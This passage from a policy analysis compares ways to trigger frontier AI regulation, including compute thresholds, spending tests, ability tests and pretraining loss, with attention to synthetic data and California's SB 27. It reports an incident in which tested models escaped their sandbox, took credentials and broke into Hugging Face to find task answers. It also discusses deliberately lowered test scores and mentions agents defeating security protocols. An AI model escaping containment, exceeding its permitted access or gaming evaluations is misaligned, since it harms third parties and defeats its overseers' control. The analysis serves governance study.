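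Another option is to flag models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Regulators could use scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, to estimate how much compute a model needed. This method would constantly flag distilled models and models from efficient developers. A regulator that trusted outside estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models would have wrongly suspected the company of misreporting it. A flag would justify asking what teacher model a developer used, if any, but it would be weak evidence that the developer lied.

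Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers. An employee may know that a developer's figures are false even when they are consistent with each other, or know which model generated the training data when no test can show it.

### Why data generation is hard to recognise

In a large training run, thousands of chips update one set of parameters together. They have to exchange results at every step, so developers put them near each other on a fast network, which makes the run easy to notice.

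Generating data needs none of this, because the developer runs many separate copies of the teacher that don't have to communicate. A trillion-parameter teacher fits on about 16 H100s if each parameter takes one byte. Generating the hypothetical student's 5 trillion tokens in three months would take about 3,200 chips at 40% utilisation. That is 200 groups of 16, which could be in different cities.

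Generating synthetic data also involves the same computation as serving customers, since in both cases a finished model reads prompts and writes answers. Whether this counts as training compute depends on how someone later uses the text, which a cloud company's records don't show. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could probably detect work that a developer had split up to avoid regulation. But even after linking the scattered jobs, they would need the developer's internal records to tell whether the output went to customers or into a dataset.

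### Accounting for all of a company's compute

Compute-allocation accounting breaks down a company's total computing by purpose. Without it, outsiders have to guess how much goes to each use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because Google doesn't reveal how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses.

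Anthropic published estimates of its own research compute use on 17 September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It included compute because it considers it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of research compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These estimates cover only one company for one week, and neither shows how much compute went into generating data. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams have.

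Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives a rough comparison. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. These figures measure spending rather than chip-hours, but a company is legally liable for false statements in such a filing, so it has a strong reason to be careful.

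Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a fuller system in November. The company would log every job with its chip-hours, its owner or user and, depending on the type of job, the model and data involved. AI tools and staff would then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would verify them. The proposal includes an invented example:

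| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities, including training and data generation | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output later feeds into training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 2% row matters most for synthetic data. The log has a field for whether a model's output, paraphrased or not, feeds into training, which cloud records lack. Data generation counts as capabilities research from the start, so nobody has to decide whether it was part of a particular training run.

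Other cases are harder to classify because much safety research also makes models more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let some capabilities research pass as harmless.

Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor must confirm that the visible compute went where the company claims and make sure there is no hidden compute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) deals with part of the second task, proposing a way for a cluster's operator to prove that it ran no undeclared jobs. Chips that log their own activity could give more assurance, but Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology was not yet available.

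Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%, but this figure is an estimate, not the result of a trial audit. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

A 6% error would be small for judging how a company divides its compute, but large compared with a compute threshold for a single model. If the error is 6% of all the compute at a company with a million H100s, it is equivalent to 60,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^25 operations in five days and 10^26 in seven weeks. The logs would be more useful for thresholds than the published totals. An auditor could start from one model, find the jobs that generated its data, and add up their compute, which is close to the count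 the European Commission asks for. But if the developer bought the text from another company, its logs would not include the jobs that generated it.

### Checks available under existing powers

The EU's AI Office can already do the simplest checks. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request a provider's technical documentation, which has to cover training compute, training time, energy use and the origin of the data. Officials could compare the hardware, parameter and electricity estimates for any general-purpose model. They could also ask which teacher models the provider used, how many tokens each one generated and how many the provider discarded. Article 91 also covers any other information needed to assess compliance, so they could try asking for a sample of the dataset and running a classifier on it.

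If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, with access that can include source code. A lineage test on the parameters might fit within this power, but the article doesn't explicitly mention parameters, so a provider could object. A watermark test would also need help from the teacher model's owner.

Regulators need no special powers to flag models that perform better than their reported compute would suggest, because anyone can run public benchmarks. The EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act lets regulators demand cloud companies' records or make those companies check their customers' identities.

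California has fewer ways to check what a developer used. SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks, but it does not require developers to report a compute total that the state could verify.

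## Rules triggered by a developer's spending or a model's tested abilities

A regulator can apply its rules to large companies, or to models that do well in tests, instead of relying on a compute total. A company's revenue and spending appear in its accounts, and anyone with access to a finished model can test it, whoever wrote its training data. Synthetic data causes fewer problems for these measures than for compute, but it still weakens most of them.

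### Rules for companies instead of models

California already uses a company-level test. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Lawmakers raised this threshold during the debate to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047), in 2024. That bill also had a financial test but applied it to individual models. It would have covered a fine-tuned version of a large model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, far more than the few thousand dollars DeepSeek spent fine-tuning the Qwen model.

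Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the fuller case for regulating companies in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argued that many risks depend on how a company works as a whole, including how it protects its models and uses them internally. They also argued that a law could apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research.

Synthetic data strengthens the argument for regulating companies rather than individual models. Suppose a company trains one very large model, never sells it, and uses it to write exercises for training four smaller models that it does sell. Under a compute threshold, a regulator has to decide how much of the large model's compute to count toward each small one. A rule for the whole company avoids that question, because the same company is responsible for all five models and any generated text it discarded.

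Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but is a poor guide to its models. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing stays below any revenue threshold, and a company whose sales rise sharply in January has no heavier duties under SB 53 until the following year. Research spending is more relevant to a regulator, since a company pays for chips and staff before it has a model to sell.

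Synthetic data would rarely affect whether a company crosses a large spending threshold, such as $1 billion. At $2 an hour for an H100, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Training the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter student and generating its synthetic text would cost about $16 million, or $58 million if the developer discarded three quarters of the text.

For the same reason, a spending threshold misses small companies that distil strong models cheaply. In the findings of *California SB 53*, lawmakers accepted that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that new legislation might then be needed. The state's technology department reviews the law's definitions every year, according to KPMG (2026).

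Supporters of company-level rules can reply that a small company usually needs a large company's model as its teacher. A law could make the large company check who buys its model's output in bulk. That would help until someone released an equally good teacher model for anyone to download.

Large companies could also outsource work, and data generation is unusually easy to outsource. A vendor can rent a model, have it write exercises and marking schemes, and sell the result as a finished dataset. If a law counts only what a developer spends on its own chips and staff, the purchase may not count. A legislature could fix this by including the price of purchased data, which the developer can take from the invoice. Counting compute is harder because the developer has to estimate how much the vendor used.

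### Designation in the EU

The EU AI Act already lets the Commission consider a model's abilities when deciding whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Besides the dataset criterion, it considers the model's number of parameters, training compute, types of input and output, test results, number of registered users, and reach among businesses. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

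Designation suits distilled models because it has no fixed formula. DeepSeek's R1 used about a third of the threshold compute, but the Commission could have designated it based on its test results. The Commission could also treat a strong teacher model as evidence of a dataset's "quality", although the Act does not mention teachers. If training summaries name the teacher models, officials would know which students to examine first.

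The drawback is that officials have to make a case for each model, while a compute threshold applies automatically. Much of the evidence also arrives late, since a model has no users before release. User counts work poorly for a model that people download and run themselves, because they don't have to register with anyone. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but the provider may have released a successor by then.

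### Tests of a model's abilities

A law could instead apply to any model that scores above a set level in tests. This would cover a strong student model regardless of how much compute was used to train its teacher model. Tests would have immediately distinguished the Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output from the original Qwen model, even though their training compute differed by less than 0.1%.

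But generated practice material can raise a test score more than it raises the underlying ability. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in some field, and a test of that field has 100 questions, 30 of them of one type. The developer has a teacher model write thousands of variations on that type, and the model learns to solve 95% of them. Its expected score rises from 60% to 70.5%, though it has improved at only one type of problem.

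This can happen even if no one intends to cheat. A teacher model that has memorised a public test may reproduce the questions with different names and numbers, which a search for exact copies would miss. The best remedy is to test models on new questions. Abdin and colleagues tested phi-4 on American school mathematics competitions from November 2024, held after they had collected the training data.

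High scores are good advertising, but a legal threshold gives developers who want to avoid extra duties a reason to prefer low ones. A developer could save the practice material until after the official test, or fine-tune the model on generated wrong answers to questions like those on the test. A regulator that uses scores as a trigger therefore has to guard against artificially low scores as well as inflated ones.

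Tests also come late, and the developer may already be using the model internally when the results arrive. Testing partly trained versions helps only somewhat, because reasoning training happens near the end and can produce large gains quickly. A model may also become more capable after the test, when a user gives it tools or fine-tunes it on another model's output.

### OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss

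Pretraining loss is available earlier than most test results. It measures how well a model predicts unseen text before post-training. It is the average of the penalty −log q over a long passage, where q is the probability the model gave the correct token. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same loss as a number of equally likely choices, which here is two.

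On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He thinks most of a modern model's intelligence comes from prediction, and that later methods mainly put that intelligence to use.

He also proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

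OpenAI supported the proposal with the losses of 13 of its models, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.90 to 0.69 would take more than nine years at the old rate and 16 months at the new one.

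The acceleration may be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern and that OpenAI acknowledged how little text it had measured. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

Comparing different companies' models is harder still, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,260. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,400 tokens, its model's loss is 0.90 per token. If the other's splits it into 1,800, its model's loss is 0.70 per token, which would seem to put it in Pachocki's range. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so this would be a problem in practice. Measuring loss per character on a shared text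 would solve the problem, but someone would have to keep that text out of every company's training data.

### Anthropic's objections to a loss limit

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. He welcomed the data and the idea of shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss alone would be a poor limit.

First, a limit based on loss misses the capability that reinforcement learning adds. The three Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. In the figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and GPT-4.5 about 0.876. A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

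Faisal reports that Kaplan describes loss as a lower bound on ability. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss is weak evidence that it is not. A regulator could therefore use a low loss to add a model to its list, but should not use a high loss to exempt one.

His second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse without weakening the final model. For example, it could leave most computer code out of pretraining and teach programming afterwards with generated exercises. The loss on a test of code would be high, but the finished model might program just as well. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Kaplan's view that developers can also game an index of many tests, but would sacrifice more by doing so. That is plausible, since a model that does badly on a wide range of tests is usually a worse product.

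Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and that flawed ones appear to have contributed to recent incidents. Models can now generate such environments, as with Kimi K2. A loss limit could therefore increase the use of synthetic data whose influence is especially hard to measure.

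Kaplan still considers loss a far better measure of ability than total training compute. Loss is especially useful when a teacher model writes the pretraining text, because it falls if the text helps the student model predict better, and nobody has to work out how much compute the teacher used or how much text the developer discarded. But loss also depends on the text used to test the model. A model trained mostly on textbook-style exercises may predict ordinary web pages poorly and still reason well, as phi-4's strong reasoning and weak factual recall suggest.

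Distillation during post-training does not change a model's pretraining loss. DeepSeek's Qwen student has the same pretraining loss as the original Qwen model, so a regulator that relied on loss would have seen no difference between them.

Kaplan would add a score for overall ability after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability score would catch the models trained on R1's outputs. The research estimate describes a company rather than a model, so his proposal combines company-level and model-level measures.

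### California's review of its law

California began to reconsider SB 53 after an incident at OpenAI in late July 2026. According to a California Assembly committee, OpenAI was testing two advanced models on cybersecurity tasks with their usual safety restrictions reduced or disabled. The models used a previously unknown flaw in the software linking their isolated test environment to the internet to escape. They inferred that the answers to the tasks might be stored on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. They then obtained credentials, took over outside computers and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

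SB 53 did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A lower compute threshold would probably not have changed that, because outside estimates already put OpenAI's largest models above 10^26 operations. The gap is more likely in the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The incident also matters for rules based on tests, because a model that finds the answers gets a score that is a poor measure of the tested ability.

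Newsom ordered a review in September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had worked, alone or together, to defeat companies' security protocols. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the review's recommendations, published on 18 November. Under these, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, the "kill switch" in the headline of LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors.

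None of these main recommendations depends on the 10^26 threshold. Standards for every AI company would cover a small firm that distils a strong model for $6 million, which SB 53's compute and revenue tests both miss. They would also cover thousands of firms whose models pose little risk, so the state would still need a way to choose which ones to examine closely.

### AB 1 and SB 27

On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced two bills that build on the review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes AB 1 as a tougher version of SB 53, with stronger enforcement and independent evaluators working inside the companies. It would also lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. This would cover many of the Claude models that Anthropic trained below 10^26, but R1 and the models distilled from it would still be exempt.

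SB 27 would go further and slow some AI research directly. It would apply to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the bill's two main limits, which would start on 1 April 2027. One would cap the share of a company's compute that can go to frontier research, including training. The other would require a waiting period after each change to a frontier model's parameters. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the waiting period.

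During the wait, the company could train and test the new model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve frontier designs or training processes. Generating training exercises for the next frontier model seems to fall under that ban. If so, SB 27 would limit when a company may use its newest model to help train the next one, which the compute thresholds now in force do not do.

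Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. Their main criticism is that it exempts models under 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with small new models while its large ones were waiting. They think algorithms are improving so fast that a new model below the threshold can probably beat the larger, older models whose wait is over.

That depends on how fast efficiency is improving. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it improves sixfold a year. At that rate, a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would match one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP about 11 months earlier, so a four-month wait would still have a considerable effect. The criticism is stronger if progress has sped up since then, as OpenAI's loss figures suggest.

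Distillation would make the exemption more valuable. A company could have its newest large model write training text for a student model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, then immediately use the student for research. The ban on using the large model's output might not apply, because the student would not be a frontier model under the bill. Closing this gap would require a clear rule that a model still in its waiting period may not generate training data for any other model.

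The spending test has a similar gap. Lifland and colleagues note that the $1 billion includes only research on models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company could fall below $1 billion by moving enough of its work to smaller models. The dispute over what counts as training compute also affects this test. If SB 27 uses SB 53's definition, which may leave out data generation, research on the hypothetical student might not count towards the $1 billion.

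They also worry that companies could outsource research. A startup could use a large developer's newest model without any wait, and its work would not count towards the developer's cap. The results might then go back to the developer, easily in the form of a dataset, since buying training data is already routine. The price of the dataset might not count towards the cap either, because the bill's definition of spending covers compute and staff pay.

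The bill would not require independent checks of companies' compute reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Each company could also choose how to measure its own compute.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Their sponsors include California's attorney general, which improves their chances, but the legislature had just begun its session when the bills appeared.

### How the other laws compare

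New York and Illinois have mostly followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes California's SB 53 as a model for the other two, and lists which companies to cover among the first decisions California has to make. If AB 1 passes, California's threshold will be a tenth of New York's and Illinois's.

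Congress could override state rules. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws specifically on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it yet. Among federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act defines frontier models by compute alone, while Anthropic's proposal adds a revenue or spending test.

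The EU and California differ most in how they combine their tests. In the EU, a model is subject to extra duties if it exceeds the compute threshold or if the Commission designates it, so the rules can cover a model whose counted compute is below the threshold. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, and SB 27 would combine compute and spending in the same way. Requiring a second test spares small companies, but it cannot extend the rules to models whose counted compute is too low. A state that wanted to cover strong distilled models would need an alternative to the compute test, such as a power to designate them.

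The table compares the options, with compute included for reference.

| Option | What it measures | When a regulator can know it | Effect of synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (EU and three states) | Operations used to train one model | Roughly, before training starts | The total may omit data generation and usually omits the teacher's training |
| Revenue test (SB 53) | The developer's size | After the financial year ends | Does not change the figure, but cheap distillation lets small companies build strong models |
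| Research spending (proposed in SB 27) | The developer's investment in frontier AI | During the year, from its accounts | Includes the developer's own data generation, but may omit purchased data and misses small companies |
| Designation (EU) | Several criteria, including test results and users | Mostly after release | Can cover distilled models, but only one at a time |
| Ability tests (part of Kaplan's proposal) | What the finished model can do | After training | Can detect distilled abilities, but practice material can distort scores |
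| Pretraining loss (OpenAI's proposal) | How well the model predicts text before post-training | At the end of pretraining, with forecasts earlier | Reflects gains from synthetic text in pretraining, but misses later distillation and reinforcement learning |
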